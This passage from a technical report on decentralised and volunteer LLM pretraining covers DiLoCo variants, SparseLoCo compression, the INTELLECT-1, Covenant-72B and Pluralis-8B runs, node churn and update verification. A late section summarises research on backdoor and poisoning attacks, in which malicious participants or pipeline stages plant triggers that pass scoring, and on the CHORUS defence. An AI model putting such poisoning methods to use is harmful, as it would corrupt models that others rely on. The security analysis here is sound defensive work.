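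v ← βv + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)

Here α is the outer learning rate and β sets how slowly old updates fade. With α = 1 and β = 0, the new model would be the average of the nodes' models. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model on eight nodes and got a lower loss with momentum (2.76) than without it (2.87).

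The nodes exchange only Δₘ, which has one value per parameter, like a gradient. Each node keeps its own AdamW running averages. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold.

For the 8-billion-parameter model on 60 Mbit/s uploads, DiLoCo would reduce the time spent on exchanges from 16 years to 12 days. But a card that processes 4,096 tokens per step would compute for about 20 minutes and then wait 2.4 hours for the exchange, so it would be busy only 12% of the time. DiLoCo is not enough for a home connection unless each node has a much larger share of the batch.

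It's unclear how far H can rise for large models. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that larger models lost less from infrequent synchronisation. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that 1,000 local steps had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters and made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. The smallest model also used a different text collection, so size may not explain the difference.

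### Exchanging the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. The connection is idle during the local steps and the processor is idle during the exchange, so even a node whose compute intensity exactly meets the threshold would spend half its time waiting.

Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version from Google, divides the parameters into pieces and gives each piece p its own time slot tₚ. The nodes exchange piece p at every step t for which

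t mod H = tₚ

With three pieces and H = 30, for example, nodes might exchange the first piece at steps 10, 40 and 70, the second at steps 20, 50 and 80, and the third at steps 30, 60 and 90. The outer step works as before but applies to one piece at a time. Nodes continue training during the exchange and receive the updated piece a few steps later.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split each model into 24 pieces and exchanged one piece per step, which kept traffic on the connection steady. Each piece was exchanged once every 24 steps, and each exchange had two steps to finish. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained this way on eight groups of chips matched those trained with ordinary data parallelism. After a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for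 its data-parallel equivalent.

Eight is a small number of groups, and the delay can do more harm when there are more. *LACCO* (2026) compared several ways to overlap communication with computation, using a model of 134 million parameters and 30 local steps:

| Method | Loss with 2 copies | Loss with 16 copies |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (nodes wait) | 2.941 | 3.143 |
| LACCO | 2.953 | 3.154 |
| Delayed DiLoCo | 3.027 | 3.353 |
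| Eager DiLoCo | 2.946 | 3.445 |

In Eager DiLoCo, each node applies its own latest update before it has received the others', using it to estimate the average. The estimate is good with two copies, where a node's own update is half of the average, but poor with 16. The LACCO method avoids the problem by applying only updates that all nodes share, and it stayed within 1% of DiLoCo throughout. Nodes can therefore keep computing while they exchange updates with little harm to training, but how they do this matters once a run has many nodes.

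### SparseLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues attack the size of each exchange. In SparseLoCo, a node sends only the largest changes, stores each of them coarsely, and carries everything it didn't send into the next round. If eᵣ is the remainder that node r has kept, the node calculates

aᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ

sent = Q(Top-k(aᵣ))

eᵣ ← aᵣ − sent

Top-k keeps the k largest values and Q rounds them. The nodes average what they receive, multiply the average by an outer learning rate, and subtract the result from the shared parameters. There is no other momentum.

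Keeping the remainder, which researchers call error feedback, prevents small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.1 in every round, β is 0.95, and the node sends only values above 0.35. The stored total grows from 0.1 to 0.195, 0.285 and 0.371, so the node sends it in the fourth round.

The method applies Top-k by cutting each parameter matrix into 64 × 64 blocks of 4,096 values and picking the largest values in each block. It rounds each chosen value to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. Each value's position in its block must also be sent, which takes 12 bits without further encoding, so positions make up most of the data a node sends. Better encodings can roughly halve the number of bits per position.

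Sarfi and colleagues tested this with a 512-million-parameter model, eight nodes and 15 local steps:

| Method | Values sent | Size of one update | Exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

When it sent only 3.12% of the values, SparseLoCo had nearly the same loss as ordinary training and sent almost 900 times less data over the whole run. It also did better than DiLoCo, which sent thirty times as much per exchange. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the stored remainder serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum. When they added Top-k to DiLoCo and kept the original momentum, the results were poor.

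It matters a lot which values are sent. Sending a random 3.12% of the values instead of the largest 3.12% raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding the values to 2 bits made no visible difference, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79.

H and c appear in the formula as if a project could raise them independently. The experiments show that it can't. With longer intervals, the nodes have to send a larger share of the values to get the best result:

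| Local steps | Best share tested | Share per training step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.12% | 0.21% | 2.70 |
| 50 | 12.5% | 0.25% | 2.78 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.25% | 2.82 |

The traffic per training step is almost the same in all three cases. A run with many local steps has more to send at each synchronisation, so the best setting sends about as much data as before and still gives a worse model. On these results, a project with a fixed data allowance should synchronise fairly often and compress heavily, unless latency makes each exchange slow.

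SparseLoCo can also exchange the model in pieces. In a test on a model with 1 billion parameters, using three pieces cut peak traffic to a third and left the loss unchanged.

### Averaging a few weights at a time

The run in *Agora* used a different method, AsyncSPARTA, to keep weights similar across nodes that held the same layers. Avraham and colleagues describe each node applying its own gradients immediately while, in the background, the nodes average a small, fixed share of their weights. They exchange weights rather than updates, so there is no outer step, and the copies never become identical. This works because weights change slowly, so an average is still useful when it arrives a little late.

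A volunteer's share of the model was about 0.9 billion parameters. In a full ring exchange with 4-byte values, each node would have to send 7.2 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. If the nodes share only 5% of the weights each time, each sends 360 megabytes in 48 seconds. If they pick different weights each time, they average each weight about once in 20 exchanges.

The close match in loss with the centralised reference run suggests that this does little harm. Per unit of computing power, the run processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a centralised cluster of H100s. The 37% shortfall includes every source of inefficiency, including nodes that left, so averaging must account for less than that.

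### INTELLECT-1

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which was an early demonstration that DiLoCo works over the internet at this size. The run used up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each. The nodes took 100 local steps per round and sent updates as 8-bit numbers, which is fourfold compression, so H × c was 400.

The nodes computed for about 38 minutes per round and synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time computing. With 14 nodes and one byte per value, a ring exchange requires each node to send about 18.6 gigabytes. Sending that much in 8.3 minutes requires an average upload speed of 300 Mbit/s. At a typical home upload speed, the exchange would have taken 41 minutes, longer than the computing.

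The model was weak even for its time. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of computing. The two models also differ in data and design, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much of the weakness was due to DiLoCo.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI released a much larger model in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo. The training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eighteen times as much as the run in *Agora*. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a scoring system chose up to 20 contributors in each round. Rounds had 16.9 contributors on average, and at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run.

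Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in training Covenant-72B to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are data-centre chips. Each node had to hold everything needed to train the whole model, about 1.2 terabytes. It also had to store SparseLoCo's remainder, which took turns with the optimiser's records in the chips' memory. The number of tokens processed implies that each node did about as much computing as 51 RTX 5090s. Covenant-72B is good evidence that servers in different places can train a large model together over the internet, but it isn't evidence that a volunteer grid of home PCs can.

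In each round, a node took 30 local steps in a fixed window of 20 minutes. It then sent the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, at 14 bits per value including the address. Compared with 4-byte values, the compression is

4,096 × 32 bits ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

This makes H × c about 4,400, eleven times INTELLECT-1's value. The setting is also harsher than the best ones in the small experiments, since the nodes sent only 0.05% of the values per training step.

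Each node uploaded its update to its own cloud storage, and the others downloaded it from there. Nodes did not have to accept incoming connections, so this would work behind a firewall, as BOINC does. Communication took 70 seconds per round on average, which left the chips busy 94.5% of the time. At that pace, the roughly 6,200 rounds would have taken about three months.

The finished model scored close to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023:

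| Benchmark | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 80.4 |

LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, which makes Covenant-72B's result look better, but Covenant-72B had newer text collections. A short final phase of training on selected data, including instructions and mathematics, raised its MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in one place, so the comparison can't show how much the compression reduced quality, though it does rule out a disastrous loss. A model on a level with LLaMA-2-70B is far behind the best models of late 2026.

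### Checking the bandwidth

Lidin and colleagues give the 70 seconds under the assumption that no node exceeds 500 Mbit/s of download and 110 Mbit/s of upload. These limits can't apply to a whole node. One update has a size of

72.7 billion × 64/4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

With 20 contributors, a node uploads 2 gigabytes and downloads 38. At the stated speeds, the upload would take about two and a half minutes and the download ten. Moving this much data in 70 seconds requires at least 230 Mbit/s up and 4.3 Gbit/s down, even if both transfers run simultaneously and compression takes no time.

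An earlier run with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 nodes has the same problem. Sarfi and colleagues report 12 seconds of communication and a peak speed of 500 Mbit/s. But with the same compression as Covenant-72B, each node would have had to download about 3 gigabytes, which takes 49 seconds at that speed.

In both cases, the times would roughly fit if the speeds were eight times as high. The figures might be in megabytes per second instead of megabits, or apply to each of a node's eight chips. Neither paper confirms either explanation. The papers do support the conclusion that the communication took 70 seconds on connections that must have been much faster than an ordinary home's.

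If the limits were real, a node would have been busy only about 62% of the time, which is still workable. If nodes could spread the traffic over the 20 minutes of computing, as in Streaming DiLoCo, they would need only about 250 Mbit/s down and 13 Mbit/s up, which many fibre connections provide. For a run with 20 nodes, the chips and memory are harder to find at home than the bandwidth.

### Downloads grow with the number of nodes

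Each node in Covenant-72B's arrangement downloads every other node's update, so the amount it downloads grows with the number of nodes, unlike in a ring exchange. With 1,000 nodes, each would have to download 2 terabytes per round, which would take an hour even at 4.3 Gbit/s.

More nodes also mean that each has less to compute, because they share the same batch. Doubling their number halves the computing time per round and doubles the download. Take an 8-billion-parameter model, a batch of 8.4 million tokens as in *Agora*, and Covenant-72B's 30 local steps and compression. If every node is an RTX 5090 with enough memory, on 60 Mbit/s up and 92 down, one round takes this long:

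| Nodes | Computing | Upload | Download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 hours | 29 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 24 minutes | 29 seconds | 31 minutes |
| 330 | 7 minutes | 29 seconds | 1.7 hours |

Above about 87 nodes, downloading takes longer than computing. The upload, which is the main obstacle in a ring exchange, has become trivial.

A server could add up the updates and send every node the total. Because nodes choose different values to send, the total contains far more values than any single update. With enough nodes, it has a value for every parameter and, uncompressed, is as large as 146 separate updates. Unless the server also compresses the total, adding up the updates greatly reduces the data each node downloads only in very large runs.

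Each node can also exchange data with only one or two others. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) pair up the nodes at random in each round, and each node combines its own changes with its partner's. The pairs change every round, so information gradually spreads to all the nodes. Each node's traffic stays the same no matter how many join, and a node with a slow connection can take fewer local steps instead of delaying the rest.

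The copies then differ slightly throughout the run, and the final model is their average. With 30 local steps, the method came close to DiLoCo in quality. As described, it sends full sets of parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that means sending 32 gigabytes to one partner, which takes 71 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. A grid of home machines would therefore still need to combine the method with compression.

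### What many replicas cost

Even with unlimited bandwidth, local steps can make the trained model worse, and the effect grows with the number of replicas (copies of the model that train separately between synchronisations). Charles and colleagues measured this effect for up to eight replicas and 30 local steps. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. Two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters.

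Making up for a small difference in loss can take a lot of computing. In the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss falls roughly as N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters in the model. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to N, computing grows as N². Making up for a loss that is 1% too high therefore takes about 23% more computing.

Epoch AI concludes from their data that going from one replica to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in computing. It then extends this to 10,000 nodes. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the factor becomes

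1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it is very weak evidence. It extrapolates a trend measured from one to eight replicas by a factor of more than a thousand. It also does not account for model size, although the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. By the conversion above, the penalty for going from one replica to eight is a factor of about 2.3 at 35 million parameters and 1.35 at 2.4 billion.

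The factor also depends on the choice of formula. Charles and colleagues fitted all their results with a single law in which loss grows as M^0.0116 for M replicas. At 10,000 replicas, that law implies a factor of almost 9 instead of 6. Another formula better predicted the results for their largest tuned model, but it puts M into the exponent of N and would give absurd losses for 10,000 replicas. They leave finding the right formula as an open problem.

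Measurements from 2026 go much further than eight. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained small models with up to 128 replicas and 30 local steps. They also tested IsoLoCo, their own variant. The table gives the loss compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens:

| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
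|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | – | – |

DiLoCo loses more computing as replicas are added than Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests. A loss 16.5% too high corresponds to training with roughly 25 times less computing, while the extrapolation gives a factor of 2.6 for 128 replicas. I converted loss to computing using a scaling law for a different text collection, so 25 is a rough figure, but that can't explain so large a gap.

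One reason for the large penalty is that the replicas split a batch of fixed size. With 128 replicas, each processed only 4,096 tokens per step, so its local steps followed very noisy gradients. A larger total batch would help somewhat. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size roughly doubles between one replica and eight, so each of the eight still processes only about a quarter as much text per step as a single replica would.

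IsoLoCo avoids part of this penalty without extra communication. It treats each averaged update as a set of independent directions, some much stronger than others, and gives them all the same strength before applying the update. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the few strongest directions. For the 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas, IsoLoCo reduces the penalty from a factor of about 6 to about 2, slightly better than Epoch AI's extrapolation. Horoi and colleagues have not yet tested it with strong compression or on models above 1 billion parameters.

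Several machines can hold one replica together, so a grid can have fewer replicas than machines. At 6 cards per replica of an 8-billion-parameter model and 48 per replica of a 72-billion-parameter one, a grid of 10,000 cards with 24 gigabytes each could hold up to about 1,700 replicas of the smaller model or 200 of the larger. Both numbers are above the 128 that Horoi and colleagues reached, but 200 is only moderately higher, and larger models have so far lost less from each added replica.

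## Unreliable and untrusted machines

When a volunteer's machine drops out, a BOINC project loses one job and reissues it. Ordinary synchronised training has to wait for every node at every step, so one slow node delays the whole run, and a missing one can stop it.

Volunteers' machines are often unavailable. Anderson and Fedak found in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* that BOINC was running 81% of the time on the average machine in SETI@home, and that the owner let it compute for 84% of that time. The average machine was therefore available about 68% of the time. If ten such machines had to compute simultaneously, and their owners' habits were unrelated, all ten would be available about 2% of the time. For twenty machines, this falls below 0.05%.

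Some machines also leave for good. The average machine stayed in the pool for 91 days, so a grid of 330 would lose one about every seven hours.

Data centres have failures too. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. But Meta owned the cluster, so it could swap in a spare machine and restart from the last checkpoint. Avraham and colleagues explain that standard training software fixes the list of machines at the start. If one disappears while the machines are exchanging data, the others wait until a time limit runs out, and then the whole job aborts.

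### DeDLOC

Diskin and colleagues' 2021 volunteer training run used a system called DeDLOC. Each node adds to the batch at its own pace, so a slow node contributes less instead of holding up the others. A node that misses a step downloads the current parameters from another node and continues from there.

The exchange of gradients is more fragile. In experiments with several hundred volunteers, most steps had at least one participant with network trouble. If each of 100 nodes fails in 1% of exchanges, an exchange that needs all of them succeeds only 37% of the time. DeDLOC can instead average gradients in small groups. A group of ten succeeds 90% of the time, and a node that fails disrupts only its own group. For the next round, the nodes regroup so that each new group has one member from every old one. After two rounds, every node has the average of all 100.

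DeDLOC also gives nodes with fast connections more of the work of adding up gradients. In one test, 16 cloud machines with connections of 50 to 200 Mbit/s trained about 2.5 times more slowly than the same machines at 25 Gbit/s. Dividing this work according to connection speed made the slow setup about 47% faster. Adding four helper machines without graphics cards raised the gain to over 60%.

The real volunteer run produced sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other people contributed 91 devices, of which 15 to 35 were usually active at once. They could use free cloud platforms or their own computers, and the researchers added 16 cloud machines with one graphics card each. Training took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as a conventional run on eight V100s. On a news classification test, sahajBERT scored 92.0, compared with 90.1 for a much larger multilingual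 model.

The average device training sahajBERT used 6.95 gigabytes of traffic per hour, or about 15 Mbit/s, which many home connections can carry. But sahajBERT had only 17 million parameters, about 500 times fewer than the model in *Agora*.

### Slow nodes and departures in Agora

In Agora, trainer programs assign each sequence, at each stage, to the node with the least work so far relative to its measured speed. A step ends when the nodes of a stage have together processed 2,048 sequences, regardless of how many each node processed. In a test with a model of about 1 billion parameters, some nodes processed ten times as many sequences as others, and the loss still followed that of a run with equal nodes.

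If a node stops responding, the trainer avoids it for a while and uses another. This works because nodes store nothing about a sequence between the forward and backward passes. The trainer keeps the activations and sends them again for the backward pass.

The backward pass normally returns to the node that did the forward pass, because Agora averages only a few weights at a time and copies of a stage therefore differ slightly. Letting any copy do the backward pass left the smaller model's loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, so trainers switch to a different node only if the original is unavailable.

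Averaging the weights also has to work when contributors leave. Contributors send their weights to nodes that the operator runs, and only these nodes compute averages, so none of the result is lost when a contributor leaves. If a contributor's data arrives too late, the average is computed without it. If a node fails to receive part of the average, it keeps its own values until the next opportunity.

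Training can tolerate only a limited number of node failures. Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused failures in the smaller model's averaging rounds. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed a round, and it recovered once the faulty nodes were gone. The 85% figure comes from a single run, so it is only a rough guide. In the live system, a node shuts itself down if it fails in two of its last three rounds.

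### Nodes that join late

A new node starts with an old copy of its stage, because the parameters keep changing while it downloads them. If it joined the averaging immediately, it would pull the other copies backwards. A node whose copy is more than three steps out of date, or about two and a half minutes, therefore goes through two phases:

1. For 400 steps, it receives averaged weights but contributes nothing. Each round covers 5% of the weights and there is one round every 20 steps, so this is long enough to replace all of them once.
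2. For 100 steps, it also processes real sequences to build up the optimiser's running averages. Its weights still don't count in the averaging, and its sequences don't count towards the batch.

Avraham and colleagues saw no significant spikes in the loss when nodes finished these phases. But a step took about 50 seconds, so catching up took about seven hours. A node that shuts down has to repeat the procedure when it returns, so a home computer lent for eight hours each night would spend about seven of them catching up.

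Covenant-72B handled late and missing nodes more simply. Each round had a fixed length, and the run ignored updates that arrived outside a short window at the end. It also kept more participants active than it needed, so a spare could quickly replace one that dropped out. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted.

### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, the 8.6-billion-parameter model in *Agora*, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The company used only its own nodes for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps. It then opened the run to the public, and 176 contributors supplied 330 nodes over the remaining weeks.

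The company admitted about 60 contributed nodes at a time. The run reached that limit within two days and stayed full until the end. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those that left and came back. Contributors took part for roughly 34 days, so on average a node left every 80 minutes and each stay lasted about three and a half days. A contributed node left about 600 times as often as a chip in Meta's cluster caused an interruption.

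The run kept a steady speed apart from two temporary drops. The first, around step 38,000, came when a middle stage lost much of its computing power, and the second, around step 52,000, came from a shortage of trainers. Checkpoints were about seven hours apart, and several nodes typically left in that time, so the run would hardly have advanced if every departure had forced a restart from the last checkpoint.

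The public run's final training loss was 2.41. The centralised reference run had a slightly lower loss throughout, but it lasted only 27,000 steps, so the comparison covers less than half of the public run. It also excludes the largest disturbance, near step 40,000, when many contributors left at once. The loss took a few thousand steps, or more than a day, to recover.

Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its cards could perform at peak, 63% as many as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a cluster of H100s. Much of the difference came from the middle stages, where the cards were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, compared with more than 80% in the first and last stages. The middle-stage cards were idle partly because they were waiting for data and partly because the company kept extra nodes in those stages so that the run would not slow when nodes left.

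### The bandwidth budget

To join, a node needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and 200 Mbit/s of download bandwidth, with a latency of no more than 80 milliseconds. The bandwidth requirement started from an estimate of what a node in a middle stage might have to send and receive:

- **Activations and their gradients.** One compressed sequence is about 6.7 Mbit. Three forward and three backward transfers per second make 40 Mbit/s.
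- **Averaging.** A round covers 5% of the stage's 0.9 billion parameters, or about 46 million values. Sending them within ten seconds takes 73 Mbit/s with 16-bit numbers and 146 Mbit/s with 32-bit numbers.

The total is 113 or 186 Mbit/s. Avraham and colleagues then simulated different connection speeds. At 200 Mbit/s, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete. Incomplete rounds were more common at 50 and 100 Mbit/s, although nearly all of the data still arrived.

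This budget describes a worst case, and a typical home upload of 60 Mbit/s falls far short of it. Contributors processed an average of about 80 sequences per minute, less than half the assumed rate, and averaging happened only about once every 16 minutes. If a node spread the 32-bit transfer over the 150 seconds that the system allowed, it would need 10 Mbit/s for averaging instead of 146, and the total would fall to about 50 Mbit/s. A good home connection might therefore be enough, though with more failed rounds and little bandwidth left for the household's other internet use.

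Latency had a clearer effect on speed. Nodes with the lowest latency processed an average of 98 sequences per minute, and those with the highest latency processed 58. Part of this gap comes from hardware, because half of the low-latency nodes had L40S data-centre cards and none of the high-latency ones did.

### How far this was a volunteer grid

Pluralis-8B was a volunteer grid in the sense that strangers lent machines to a common project and could withdraw them at any time. But the company supplied the most critical parts of the system:

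| Part of the model | Layers | Company's nodes | Contributed nodes at once | Combined peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4,030 |
| Five middle stages | 20 | 20 | about 60 | 27,658 |
| Last stage | 6 | 16 | 0 | 8,061 |

The company's nodes in the first and last stages had a peak speed of about 504 trillion FLOP/s each. If its 20 nodes in the middle stages were equally fast, the company supplied about 56% of the run's total capacity. This estimate fits the mix of cards that contributors used. The company also ran the admission service and the nodes that computed averages.

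The contributed machines don't look much like home PCs either. Of the nodes, 55% had consumer cards (the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090), and the rest had L40S or workstation cards. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s and the median main memory was 504 GB, which suggests that many contributors used rented or institutional servers, although Avraham and colleagues don't report where the machines were. The share of RTX 4090s fell from about 32% in late May to 9% by late June, as the L40S became the most common card.

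Ordinary volunteers would have faced other obstacles. A node had to accept incoming connections, which home firewalls usually block. Admitted clients had typically spent 5.8 hours requesting a place. The run is strong evidence that training can continue while nodes constantly leave, but much weaker evidence that it can rely on people who lend their home computers only when they aren't using them.

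### Running each job twice

A machine that returns a wrong answer can do more damage than one that returns nothing. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes BOINC's working assumption that everything except the project's servers is unreliable and possibly malicious. Einstein@Home required matching results from three volunteers in its first year and from two after that.

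Running every job twice uses at least half of the computing power for checking, and slightly more when the answers disagree and a third machine has to run the job. According to Anderson, checking machines less often once they have a good record brings the total computation close to that of running each job once, while keeping the error rate low even if some volunteers are malicious.

Correct answers don't always match exactly, because processors and mathematical libraries round numbers differently. Some programs accept small differences. In others, such as many physical simulations, the differences grow until the results no longer agree. For these programs, BOINC sends both copies of a job to machines of the same type.

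Training has similar rounding problems and leaves less time for checking. A BOINC project can wait weeks for a second machine to repeat a job, and it can discard a bad result without affecting other jobs. In training, a bad update changes the parameters from which every node continues. Occasional checks are also riskier in training, because a node with a good record could send one harmful update and do lasting damage before anyone notices.

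### Scoring updates with Gauntlet

Covenant-72B used a different method, Gauntlet, which measures whether an update helps the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own digital currency. A program called a validator takes the current parameters θ, applies a participant's update Δ on its own, and compares the loss L on a small sample of text:

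score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

The factor β makes the trial step smaller than a real one, which reduces noise. If the update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.498, it scores 0.002. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks participants against each other and keeps a long-term rating.

Participants can see each other's updates, so one could copy another's instead of training. To detect this, the validator assigns each participant its own text. An update from real training on that text should improve the model more on that text than on randomly chosen text, while a copied update should show no such difference. The same test discourages people from registering several times and submitting the same work.

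Checks that need less computation cover more participants in each round. The validator tests whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few parameters to see whether the participant has the current model. Each failure cuts part of the participant's score by a quarter, so five in a row reduce that part to about 24% of its starting value.

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. It matched a conventionally trained model on one benchmark and came within half a point on two others. Participants could train on as much text as they liked, so the total is uncertain, but it is estimated at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The result shows that an open run can produce a sound model, but it does not show how much computing the scoring wastes.

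During Covenant-72B's training, about 31% of active participants did not have their update accepted in an average round. Some of those updates were poor and others were surplus, so the figure includes the overhead of spare capacity as well as of checking. The total is still less than the overhead of running everything twice.

Scoring can also miss damaging updates. In the smaller run, the validator scored only five participants per round but averaged the updates of the best 15, so at least ten of those updates went into the model unscored each round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could send one damaging update before its rating falls. The simplest such attack is an update with enormous values, which would overwhelm the others in the average. They prevent this by scaling every update to the same size. In Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to the median size.

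Gauntlet also works best when all nodes have the same parameters. An early version let them drift apart, and it became hard to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the models. Agora deliberately lets copies of the model drift, which makes slow nodes easier to tolerate but their work harder to check. Each contributor also has only four layers, which can't produce a loss by themselves, so a validator would have to combine them with the rest of the model to score the contributor's work.

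### Checking the client instead

Agora tries to keep bad participants out. Before a node joins, an admission service checks its hardware and connection, whether other nodes can reach it, and whether it is running an unmodified copy of the software. Participants must also identify themselves. Approved nodes receive a short-lived signed credential, and other nodes refuse connections without one. The company can exclude a node by not renewing its credential. DeDLOC also limited access to a list of approved participants.

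These checks use almost no computing power, but they make the run depend on one organisation. They also restrict what participants can do. BOINC projects, by contrast, check the results, so they can let volunteers compile their own versions of a program. Gauntlet rewards participants for improving the training script.

The main weakness is that the software runs on a machine somebody else controls. An attacker who got a modified version past the check could send false activations or weights. The averaging gives more influence to nodes that report processing more sequences, so the attacker might also exaggerate its sequence count. Agora has alerts for exploding gradients and similar faults, but a subtle change might not trigger them.

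### Backdoors

Subtle changes are the hardest to detect with any of these methods. A backdoor, for example, makes a model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. An update that plants a backdoor can still lower the loss on ordinary text and get a good score from Gauntlet.

An attacker may not need much influence over training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor hardly changes as models and their training data grow. A participant in Covenant-72B trained on at least 5,760 sequences per round, so it could mix in poisoned text while doing mostly honest work. Compression and averaging might weaken the effect of the poisoning, but there is no reason to assume they would remove it.

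Pipelines are vulnerable too. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker controls only one middle stage. The attacker trains a backdoored model in advance and uses it to alter that stage gradually during the shared training, so that the finished model answers unsafe prompts. Each stage in that experiment has a single node, whereas Agora would average a malicious node's weights with those of about 15 others, which should make the attack harder.

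Defences exist for some of these cases. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that one poisoned node can pass a backdoor to neighbours that have never trained on a poisoned example. The proposed defence, CHORUS, lets each node test incoming updates and reject suspicious ones before averaging. It cut the attack's success rate among the neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, with little extra communication. The experiments used adapters, small sets of added parameters that adjust a finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about training a whole model from scratch.

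## How much computing power volunteers could supply

Epoch AI is fairly confident that bandwidth will not hold decentralised training back for long. Its main doubt is whether anyone can gather enough machines.

### From installed hardware to usable power

Anderson and Fedak worked out how much of a pool's hardware a project can use. The size of the pool is the number of computers that join per day times the number of days each one stays. Multiplying this by the speed of an average computer gives the hardware total, and several fractions then reduce it:

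usable power = hardware total × time BOINC is running × time the owner lets it compute × processor efficiency × share given to this project × share left after double-checking

SETI@home's 330,000 computers had a combined hardware capacity of 535 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.6 billion each. They were available 68% of the time, and running every job twice halved what remained. Processor inefficiency and other BOINC projects on the same machines took roughly another 18% of the rest. That left 28% of the total, or 150 trillion FLOP/s.

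Computers stayed in the pool for an average of 91 days, so about 3,600 new ones had to join every day to keep it the same size.

The fractions are different for a training run, which can avoid running everything twice but uses its cards at far below their rated speed. In the Pluralis-8B run, Avraham and colleagues measured 24% of rated speed overall and 19% to 22% in the stages that contributors served. At 20% of rated speed and SETI@home's 68% availability, a grid would get about 14% of its cards' rated speed. That may be optimistic for home computers, because the 68% describes ordinary processors in the mid-2000s, and someone playing a game needs the whole graphics card.

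### BOINC today and Folding@home in 2020

In August 2026, BOINC had about 25,000 active participants with 131,000 computers, which together averaged 15.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Pluralis-8B sustained about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s on roughly 100 nodes. In operations per second, all of BOINC therefore equals fewer than 200 such nodes. The comparison is rough because BOINC projects do different kinds of arithmetic, but it shows that BOINC reaches little of today's computing power.

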